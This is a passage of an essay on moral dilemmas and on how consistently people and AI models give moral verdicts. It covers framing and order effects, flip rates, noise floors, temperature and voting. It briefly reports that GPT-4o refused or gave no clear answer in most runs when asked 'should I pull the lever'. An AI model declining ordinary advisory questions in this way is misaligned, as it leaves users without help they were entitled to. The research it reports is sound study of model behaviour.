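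Sayre-McCord starts with any moral theory that allows dilemmas but holds that demanding the impossible is unfair. Its "fairer counterpart" is the same theory, except that where the original requires both A and B of someone who can't do both, the counterpart requires only A or B. By the original theory's own standards, the counterpart is better in one respect, and Sayre-McCord argues that it is usually no worse in any other. For example, it need not allow Sophie to toss a coin, because she may have a separate duty to face such a choice seriously. So for every such theory there is a better one without dilemmas. If people should believe in dilemmas only if the best moral theory allows them, they should not believe in dilemmas.

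An obvious objection is that a theory can be fairer without being truer. A country's tax law might be fairer with an exemption for carers even though no such exemption exists. Sayre-McCord agrees about law but thinks morality is different, because finding out which moral principles deserve allegiance is part of finding out what the principles are. Constructivists can easily accept this view if their procedure tests principles for fairness. Realists have more reason to hesitate, since they think the moral facts might be unwelcome, but they too can treat a conviction about fairness as evidence. Sayre-McCord is torn over whether it makes sense to call morality itself fair or unfair, and he concedes that the argument fails against theories whose most basic principles entail incompatible duties.

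The argument is about blame, so Sayre-McCord need not reject the view of a judge who says that both promises bind Dora, that she must break one, and that nobody should blame her for it.

### Whether dilemmas count against realism

Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Suppose someone believes that a certain man became a British minister in October 1964 and that he was a Conservative. Learning that no Conservative became a minister that month weakens at least one of these beliefs, and once the person decides which one is false, they no longer hold it. But a thirsty, lazy man who finds that he can't have a drink without getting up doesn't become less thirsty or less lazy, and the desire he leaves unsatisfied may return as regret.

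Dora's duties seem to behave like conflicting desires. Neither duty looks weaker when she discovers that she can't fulfil both, and after she has helped Ana, her duty to Ben may survive as regret or as an effort to make it up to him. But Williams noticed that although people can escape conflicting desires by learning to want less, they can't consistently admit that they face moral claims and decide to be indifferent to them.

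He took this as evidence against realism. If moral judgments are beliefs about facts, he argued, the two "oughts" cannot both be true, so choosing correctly would rid Dora of a false belief, and she should feel relieved or pleased with herself for getting the answer right.

Philippa Foot replied in 1983 that, in one sense of "obligation", irreconcilable obligations can coexist, and that this is no more a problem for realism than clashing social engagements are. If Dora has dinner engagements with two people on the same evening, it is a plain fact that she has both. Williams can't easily object, because the two "oughts" are inconsistent only if certain principles hold, and he rejects one of these, agglomeration, and distrusts another, the exclusion rule. A realist can borrow his solution and say that Dora's two beliefs about her duties are both true, so she isn't correcting an error when she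 chooses between them.

Nick Zangwill (1999), in *Dilemmas and Moral Realism*, separates this argument about truth from another about regret. He answers the argument about truth by appealing to human ignorance and to *pro tanto* duties, which count towards what one ought to do overall without settling it. He also points out that if Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism makes sense of moral truth, Blackburn faces the same argument, so the argument doesn't clearly favour expressivism. The argument about regret is harder for realists, because a belief alone doesn't seem to explain Dora's regret, which Zangwill explains by a desire independent of the belief. This seems to make realism compatible with regret, although Williams would probably complain that it separates Dora's distress too sharply from her moral judgment. If moral judgments are treated as desires, expressivists have to explain why conflicting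 moral attitudes are a fault when conflicting desires usually aren't.

### What an evaluator can mark as inconsistent

An evaluator who hears the judge say that both promises bind Dora should first ask which kind of "ought" the judge means. If the duties are *pro tanto*, there is no inconsistency to mark. If the judge means that Dora ought, all things considered, to do each, whether the judge is inconsistent depends on which other principles they accept. A judge who also says that anyone with two duties ought to fulfil both, and that nobody ever has a duty to do the impossible, has contradicted themselves. The exclusion argument may still show that a judge who rejects one of those principles is inconsistent, but only if the judge accepts the principles that argument uses.

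An evaluator who translates answers into formulas, as Nokhiz and colleagues did with AI models' answers, can easily misjudge whether accepting a dilemma is inconsistent. Sayre-McCord notes that the impossibility of dilemmas is a theorem of standard deontic logic. An evaluator who uses this logic will find a contradiction whenever a judge accepts a dilemma, even if the judge has good reasons to reject one of the logic's principles.

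The judge may also recommend one of the acts without taking back the other duty. Williams distinguishes the "ought" that states Dora's moral duties from the "ought" in her question "What ought I to do?" A friend who tells her to go to the pictures and give morality a rest is answering that question, even if the answer is poor. "Both promises bind you, but go to Ana and apologise to Ben" is therefore a consistent reply. "Go to Ana and go to Ben" is not acceptable as final advice. Even Gowans (1994), who believes that wrongdoing is sometimes inescapable, thinks it would be incoherent to end one's deliberation by deciding to do incompatible things. A judge who says only that both promises bind leaves Dora without an answer, and the evaluator may call this judge unhelpful but not inconsistent. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, makes a similar complaint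 about deontic logic, which can describe Agamemnon's conflict but can't help him choose.

Conflicts between two people need separate treatment. In McConnell's 1988 article, Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter a doll, and the only shop in town has one left. A judge who says that Sally ought to buy it and that Frank ought to buy it has given advice that they can't both follow. But nobody can choose the combined act of Sally's buying the doll and Frank's buying it, so McConnell doubts that agglomeration makes sense across two people.

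Finally, the judge might advise Dora to go to Ana and then, in an exactly similar case, advise someone else to go to the friend in Ben's position. If the judge thinks the two claims are equal and either choice is permissible, both recommendations fit that view. But if the judge said the first time that Ana's claim was stronger, the evaluator should ask what changed.

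## Measuring how consistently people and AI models judge

Evaluators usually test consistency by asking a person or model to judge a story, then presenting it again with a single change that ought to make no difference. They might give a character a dog instead of a cat, have the main character tell the story instead of a neighbour, or ask the judge to explain the verdict before giving it. The *flip rate* is the share of these comparisons in which the verdict changes. A judge who hears 200 stories in both versions and changes 30 verdicts has a flip rate of 15%.

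That figure means little by itself, because an AI model can give different verdicts on the same text. Careful evaluators therefore also give the model the unaltered story more than once. The rate at which its verdicts change between these repeats is the *noise floor*, and only a flip rate above it is evidence that the alteration mattered.

*Normalized entropy* measures how much a judge wavers on a single case. If there are K possible verdicts, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of runs that end in each, then

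NE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ) / ln K

The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all K verdicts. Suppose a model judges Karl 15 times and can choose among five verdicts: Karl is at fault, his friend is, both are, neither is, or no verdict. It chooses "Karl" 12 times and "neither" 3 times. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the numerator is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. Dividing by ln 5, about 1.61, gives 0.31.

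The scale makes variation between runs look smaller than it is. A model that splits as evenly as possible between blaming Karl and blaming nobody scores only about 0.43, because it never uses the other three verdicts. In the example with a score of 0.31, two runs on the same story will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An evaluator who ran the original and altered stories once each would therefore see a flip in almost a third of attempts even if the alteration did nothing.

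### Order and framing effects in people

People's verdicts also shift with things that seem irrelevant, and expertise doesn't appear to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of presentation affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect, testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

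One problem described a disaster, such as a disease that will kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other respondents read the same options described by how many people would die. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about people saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the comparison group.

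These are differences between groups, not changes in individuals' answers. If the two groups of philosophers were otherwise alike, at least 47% of them would have chosen differently under the other wording. The share could be as high as 89%, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. For this sort of reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing groups can't accurately measure how much framing affects moral judgment. They tested the same people under different framings instead.

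Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the order in which people see two versions of the trolley problem affects their judgments. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker into its path. Among all respondents, 24% of those who saw Switch first gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics were no less affected by order. Their figures were 26% and 56%, which also include a version in which the victim falls through a trapdoor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the respondents to reflect and consider other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long to answer, but the order effects were no smaller.

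In the ratings, people who see Switch after Push tend to give it the same verdict they just gave Push. The order effect may therefore come partly from an effort to be consistent, because people who have condemned one killing that saves five hesitate to approve another. That effort would make each respondent's verdicts fit together better, but it would also make the group's verdicts on Switch depend more on which case came first.

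It is less clear whether order also changes people's principles. In the earlier study, 62% of philosophers given the cases in one order endorsed the doctrine of double effect (roughly, that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect), compared with 46% of those given the other order. The later study found no detectable difference, with shares of 59% and 62%.

Asking people the same question twice can show how much their judgments vary even when the question doesn't change. Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) describes a study in which people rated the same sacrificial dilemmas six to eight days apart. On average, 49% of ratings changed at least slightly, and in 14% of cases people held a judgment on one occasion that they didn't hold on the other. These results are a good reason not to expect an AI model to be perfectly consistent, but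 they are a poor benchmark for any particular score, because people remember their earlier answers and may have thought about the dilemmas in between.

### Everyday disputes, retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of this kind on everyday disputes. It uses 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged the originals three times and the altered versions once, producing 129,156 judgments of altered posts. The five possible verdicts were those in Karl's example above.

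Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant remark. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while changes to the point of view flipped 24.3%. The table's results for changes to the instructions come from a smaller set of 100 unaltered posts.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved | Free-form answer |
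|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise, since the 7.5% flip rate lies within the models' noise floors of 4% to 13%. This is too generous to the models, because noise has more chances to show up in the noise floor than in the flip rate. The noise floor counts a post if any of three runs differs from the others, whereas the flip rate compares a single new verdict with the majority of those three. If a model wavers between two verdicts with probabilities p and q, three runs fail to agree with probability 3pq, but a fourth run differs from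 the majority of the first three with probability pq(1 + 4pq), which is between a third and two thirds as much. On these assumptions, noise alone would flip only about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts across the four models. Surface edits then seem to have a small effect of their own on every model except DeepSeek. For GPT-4.1, this effect is visible without any correction.

The point-of-view effect is much larger than the noise, but its name is misleading. The posts were already in the first person, and the "first-person" rewrite mostly removed the forum's jargon, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This flipped 21.3% of verdicts, close to the 27.3% flipped by retelling the story in the third person. The models also received instructions tailored to each format. Much of the effect may therefore come from changing the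 question rather than the narrator, since someone can be at fault for a thoughtless remark without being an asshole.

The remaining rewrites added a remark meant to sway the judge and flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine has often given her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three switched to blaming him. Over the whole set, self-justification slightly increased the blame on narrators, whereas a model that told people what they wanted to hear would have blamed them less.

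Initial verdicts that nobody was at fault, like the one on the tea, were the least stable. The paper gives two figures for how often they flipped, 30% and 54%, compared with 9% for verdicts that had blamed the other party. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated normalized entropy from separate runs, flips were also more common on posts with higher entropy, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. Altering a post seems mostly to change the verdict in cases that were already close.

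### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict while keeping the story the same. Asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate field for standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. In a sample of 1,200 altered and unaltered stories, agreement between the structured formats was 67.6%. This is a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

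Repeating a question with the same prompt is a poor substitute for this test because it can make an inconsistent model look highly consistent. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models when nothing changed, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved.

The paper's claim that instructions matter more than anything in the story is harder to support. To test instructions, van Nuenen and Sachdeva picked equal numbers of stories from four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the stable ones. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of fragile cases, so its flip rates would have been higher no matter what was changed.

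The most striking figure, 55%, comes from giving the models the story with no instructions. The share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% contained no verdict. But another model sorted these free-form answers into the five categories, and some of the flips must be sorting errors, because two people who tried the same task on a sample of 100 agreed with each other only 66.1% of the time.

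Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found an even wider gap on the trolley problem. GPT-4o said yes in 14% of 100 runs when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and in 99% when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. The gap arose mostly because GPT-4o declined to advise, not because it had concluded that pulling the lever was wrong. In 69% of the "should I" runs it refused or gave no clear answer, and its clear answers split about evenly between yes and no. When Himmelreich kept the "should I" question but described the scenario in full instead of referring to it by name, GPT-4o said yes every time.

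An act can be permissible without being what one should do. In 92% of runs, GPT-4o-mini answered that pushing a man off a footbridge was permissible, but it hardly ever advised doing it. A person could hold both views without contradiction. The model's answers are weak evidence of such a position, though, because on the trolley problem it kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

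Himmelreich also found by chance that GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the same prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the version number had not changed. This is a problem for anyone who compares results from different days, so researchers should give the model the original and altered stories in the same session, preferably in mixed order.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that reason at length before answering depend less on such things as format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, which still changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models with their "thinking" mode on and off, over 100 scenarios with three runs each. Thinking changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9%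 for Qwen3.5. Verdicts varied between repeated runs in up to 7% of scenarios, so even the larger figures are hard to distinguish from random variation.

Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of Madur's ten pairs of paraphrases, with or without thinking. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that changes its verdict on 2% of pairs from one that does so on 20%. Claude also used far less thinking than Qwen, averaging 33 tokens (word fragments) per answer compared with 2,639.

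The reasons models gave were less consistent than their verdicts. Madur asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its answer, and thinking changed this label in 9% to 19% of scenarios. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason in four steps and used another model to score how closely each step matched each of five ethical theories. The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time. That theory most often had only about 35 of the 100 points divided among the five, so some of these changes may be slight. An evaluator who looks only at verdicts would miss all of them.

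### Reasons spread over a conversation

People who want advice seldom lay out the whole problem at once. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. It used 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against. Half were everyday problems and half were ones an AI agent might face. The simulated user gave the reasons in either order, in one message or two, then asked what to do. In some conversations the user also stated a moral view at the start, remarked on the weather, or mentioned a new fact relevant to the choice.

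Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers of all four models tested, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the final recommendation's score between positive and negative in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Putting the reasons in two messages instead of one switched it in 10% to 24%. Remarks about the weather barely changed the average score. When the user stated a view, GPT and both Gemini models moved towards it by up to 0.13 points on average, but Claude showed no significant change.

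Tennant and colleagues did not measure how often a model's answers change when the same conversation is repeated. They ran each conversation once, with a fixed seed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. They acknowledge that these settings don't make commercial models fully deterministic. Some of the flips may therefore be noise, especially since the dilemmas are deliberately hard.

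The direction of the shifts helps to separate noise from a real order effect. Noise should push recommendations towards the first reason about as often as towards the last. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models leaned significantly towards whichever came last, so the order effect is real in that case. When both reasons came in one message, the average effect of order was close to zero. The flips in those conversations could be noise, or order could have opposite effects in different dilemmas. Running each conversation twice would have helped to tell which.

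### The comparison with arithmetic

Tennant and colleagues compare a model whose verdict depends on order to one that outputs 3+1=4 but 1+3=5. Those two answers are enough to show that the second model can't add, without examining how it reached them. The comparison is right in one respect. If order is no reason for or against an action, then a recommendation that depends on order depends on something that isn't a reason.

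The comparison with a sum is less helpful for explaining what the mistake is. A sum has one correct answer, so at least one of the two claims is false, and anyone who can add can tell which. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. In one, the user has a small budget for a charity event and has found cheap supplies made in sweatshops. Perhaps buying them and not buying them are both acceptable, just as Dora may be free to help either friend. A closer comparison would then be with someone who is asked twice for a number whose square is 4 and says 2 the first time and −2 the second. That person is wrong only if they add that there is no other answer.

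Even so, habitually siding with whatever came last is a defect in an adviser, because it lets the last speaker decide, and that speaker may be the user looking for permission.

Some flips may also be smaller than "recommended it, then advised against it" suggests. On the scoring scale, 0.25 covers doing part of the action, such as reporting a problem privately but not publicly, and −0.25 covers getting a friend to deal with it instead. A change from 0.25 to −0.25 crosses zero, even though the two pieces of advice have much in common. Adding 1 and 3 doesn't allow for such near misses.

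Tennant and colleagues call their analysis "values-agnostic" because it doesn't grade any verdict as correct. This is true of the counting, since an evaluator can establish that two recommendations differ without knowing which is better. That is an advantage where nobody agrees on the answers. But to call the difference a fault, the evaluator must also make the moral claim, as with Dora and Karl, that the two conversations were alike in every respect that matters.

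The claim is easy to accept for order and length, but harder to accept for the user's moral view. One dilemma is whether a couple should use a surrogate mother. If the user believes that this would exploit her, an adviser might reasonably count that belief as one reason for the couple not to go ahead, because the user would be acting against their conscience. Tennant and colleagues take the defensible but not neutral ethical position that the user's view is irrelevant to what the user should do.

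Their test also has to include changes that *should* matter, since otherwise a model that answered "don't" to everything would get a perfect score. In the dilemmas for AI agents, Claude's answers hardly changed when the user gave a new reason to act, although they did change in response to new reasons against acting. Counting how often its answers flip can't show whether this is stubbornness or proper caution about what AI systems do on their own initiative.

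### Choosing what should make no difference

Much of a consistency result depends on choices evaluators make before they collect any verdicts. Adding easy cases lowers the flip rate. In Madur's study, all five models, answering without thinking, agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, and every model would have looked more consistent on a test made only of those. The number of available verdicts also affects the flip rate. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, changes to the story flipped 12.4% of verdicts overall, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The rest were changes such as from "you are at fault" to "everyone is". Counting only flips in whether the narrator was to blame would cut the rate to about 7%.

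The hardest choice is which details to treat as irrelevant. Madur's scenarios varied people's race, religion, age, occupation and criminal record, but it isn't obvious that a judge should always ignore a criminal record. One of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasive remarks, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", is evidence about the narrator, and they accept that a judge might properly respond to it. Even the weather, their example of a trivial detail, would matter if the question were whether Karl should have driven across the country.

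Similar doubts apply to the human studies. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, the safe option is better under the first wording and worse under the second, so it would be sensible to switch. They reply that people should then have shown the same pattern in the second problem they saw, where the wording was just as open to that reading. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those that people gave to the opposite wording. This is good evidence against Mandel's explanation, though they leave open that another reading might make the choices rational.

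Evaluators also differ over who should decide which differences between cases are relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 rewritten stories, and both thought that every story preserved the central conflict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for factors that philosophers would reject on reflection. Their standard is fairer to the judge, and an evaluator could apply it to an AI model by asking, in a separate conversation, whether a given difference ought to affect the verdict. If the model answers no but its verdict changes with that difference, it has broken its own standard. The evaluator would have to ask several times, in different wordings, because the model's answers about relevance may be no more stable than its verdicts.

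## Different verdicts from the same AI model on the same case

An AI model can condemn Karl in one run and excuse him in the next, even when the story and instructions are word-for-word the same. This *run-to-run variability* produces the noise floor in consistency tests. Whether it counts as inconsistency depends on where the variation comes from and whether separate runs count as the same judge.

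### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then usually picks the next token by a random draw, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the *temperature*, a setting the operator can usually change. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be picked.

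Suppose that the verdict on Karl is a single token, that the only serious candidates are "wrong" and "fine", and that the model says "wrong" 80% of the time at temperature 1. The odds are then 4 to 1, and a temperature of T raises them to the power 1/T:

| Temperature | Odds of "wrong" | Share of runs saying "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
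| 0.4 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The model's scores are the same in every row. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a temperature of 0.4, so their models' verdicts would probably have varied more at a temperature of 1.

If the model reasons before it gives a verdict, an early random choice of words can affect everything after it. An answer that opens with "Karl gave his word" may be more likely to end in blame than one that opens with "His friend managed anyway".

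### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The answers can still differ, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

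Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The scores for Karl's story can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines found this to be the main cause of the variation, though many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order.

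Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that after one token changes, the rest of the text can diverge. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that providers use to run models has begun to include this fix, though changing the hardware or numerical precision can still alter the output.

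Verdicts can also vary at temperature zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 hard questions from real court cases and asked leading models of the time, set to temperature zero, which party should win. The models sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other on the same question.

Eliminating the variation would not make the model favor either verdict more strongly. If "wrong" has a probability of 51% and "fine" 49%, a perfectly repeatable model at temperature zero will output "wrong" every time, and someone who sees only its verdicts won't know how close the case was.

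### People asked the same question again

People also sometimes give different verdicts on the same case. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people each answered at least 300 such questions, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The descriptions included how many years of life each patient would gain and how long they had been waiting. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that they were harder to recognise.

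On the three easy pairs of patients, where almost everyone favoured the same patient, people departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

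Close calls seem to explain this better than haste does. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's answers how much weight they gave to each fact, and so how close together they would rank the two patients. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the patients ranked closer together. People also took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so they don't seem to have been rushing.

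In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time on average, a similar range. Some seemed to consider fewer facts over time, while others changed in no clear direction.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations ten times each. The median configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. For people judging the controversial kidney pairs, the figure was 86% to 88%. It is hard to say from this whether models are steadier than people, because the people chose between two patients, while the models chose among five or seven points on a scale.

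### Four readings of the spread

Suppose a model condemns Karl in 80 runs and excuses him in 20. One could describe this as a judge contradicting itself, a judge changing its mind, many judges disagreeing, or a judge expressing uncertainty. These descriptions lead to different predictions, so evidence can favour one over another.

A judge contradicts itself only if it holds conflicting verdicts at the same time. A person's views on Monday and Friday are separated by time, but two runs of a model can take place at the same moment with the same internal settings, so a lapse of time doesn't excuse the conflict. How much the runs conflict depends on what verdicts they give. "Karl clearly did wrong" and "Karl clearly did nothing wrong" exclude each other, while two runs that both call the case close and then come down on different sides conflict much less. An evaluator could also show the model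 both verdicts in a new conversation. If the model defends both and finds no difference between the cases, it has contradicted itself within a single run.

A change of mind usually has a reason and lasts. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people interviewed about kidney allocation changed their view of whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Most changes in people's verdicts don't seem to be like this. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had people rate the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and then brought them back for a third session. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching again. Participants attributed only about 19% of the switches to a change of mind after thought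 or discussion.

Separate runs of a model fit this description even less well. Unless the service stores memories, no run has access to an earlier one, and an evaluator could shuffle the 100 verdicts on Karl without losing any information. A lasting shift between dates would look more like a change of mind, but it might only mean that the provider had altered the system. Such shifts seem uncommon. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) repeated the same moral prompts after a month and detected a difference in only 2 of 41 comparisons. However, the researchers had to collect one set of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers again after a rate shifted by 29 percentage points on identical text.

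If the runs are like separate judges, they can split 80 to 20 without any of them being inconsistent. An evaluator could test this by asking about several cases in each run. If the model also condemns other people who break promises in the runs where it condemns Karl, and excuses them in the runs where it excuses him, then the runs resemble judges with settled outlooks. If the verdicts vary independently from case to case, they look more like noise. This test could mislead, because a model may simply match its earlier answers in the same conversation, as people seem to do when they judge Switch after Push.

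Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers evidence that a model acts as a single judge. Huang had ten models rate the two options in each of 20 dilemmas under 24 conditions that varied the wording and the scale, always in separate calls. From the ratings Huang calculated a stance between −1 and 1, which typically varied by only about 0.14 between versions of the question. Because separate calls can't coordinate, Huang infers that a stable disposition produces the ratings. But the 0.14 figure compares averages, after subtracting the variation between runs. If each run drew a judge at random from the same large panel, the averages would be just as stable. The result therefore shows that the spread of answers is stable, but not whether the answers come from one judge or many.

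On the uncertainty reading, the spread should be widest where the case is hardest. This is roughly what happens with models, as it does with people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the written reasoning of three models for signs that they had rechecked their conclusions. When one model did this on a story, the others did so on the same story 85% of the time, which suggests that the difficulty was in the story. Models also agreed with one another far less on the stories that prompted the most rechecking, 25% of the time compared with 82%. Huang's method allows a more exact test. Leaving aside the effects of wording, it treats the probability of endorsing an option as

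p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s))

where θ is the stance calculated from the ratings and s is how gradually the verdict changes as θ passes zero. A model with a small s switches abruptly from one verdict to the other, while one with a large s gives mixed verdicts over a wider range of cases. If the spread expresses uncertainty, it should be widest where θ is near zero.

Even then, the spread isn't a direct measure of confidence. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 turned 80% into 97% in the example above, although Karl's case and the model's scores stayed the same. An evaluator would have to ask the model to state its confidence and check whether that figure matches the spread at a given temperature. Mixed verdicts could also come from indifference rather than uncertainty, if the model treats either verdict as acceptable.

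On present evidence, most of the variation looks like random draws from a fairly stable distribution that is wider for hard cases. This resembles uncertainty, or disagreement among a panel of judges, much more than a change of mind. Whether the verdicts also contradict each other depends mostly on how firmly each one is worded.

### Taking a vote

Whatever the explanation, a developer can make the verdicts steadier by running the model several times and reporting the majority. With one run each, two users of the 80% model get opposite verdicts 32% of the time. The chance that at least three of five independent runs say "wrong" is

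10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

so two users who each get a majority verdict will disagree about 11% of the time (2 × 0.942 × 0.058). The benefit is much smaller when the model is closer to evenly split:

| Share of runs saying "wrong" | Users disagree: one run each | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 48% | 42% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 26% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
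| 90% | 18% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Voting therefore helps least with the hard cases, which are the ones that produce most of the variation.

Voting also doesn't show that the majority is right. If Karl did nothing wrong, a model that blames him in 80% of single runs is mistaken 80% of the time, and taking the majority of five runs raises this to 94%. The runs differ only in their random draws and share the same training and prompt, so any bias towards blaming Karl affects them all. Voting doesn't remove the effects of wording either, because a developer who moves the instructions may get a different majority.

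### Unfairness and error

Suppose that Dora and Karl each tell the same model about their broken promise. Dora hears that she did wrong, and Karl hears that he didn't. Dora might complain both that the verdict on her is mistaken and that the model treated her worse than Karl purely by chance. If both acted wrongly, the first complaint fails but the second still holds. A model that wrongly condemned both would make two mistakes but treat them alike.

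The difference matters most where the rules allow more than one answer. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article about AI in legal practice, observes that when a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of a model's differing answers may be viable. A party who loses on such a question may be unable to point to an error, but can still object that another run might have favored them. The same applies when a model acts instead of advising. Hydari and Iqbal describe AI customer-service agents whose refund decisions can differ between runs for the same request.

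Drawing lots between two patients with equal claims to one kidney treats them equally, because only one can have it. The same 80% chance of blame for every user is a weaker defence of the model, since verdicts aren't scarce and it could have told Dora and Karl the same thing. Users' chances may not be equal in practice either, because someone who knows that the answers vary can keep asking until a favourable one appears.

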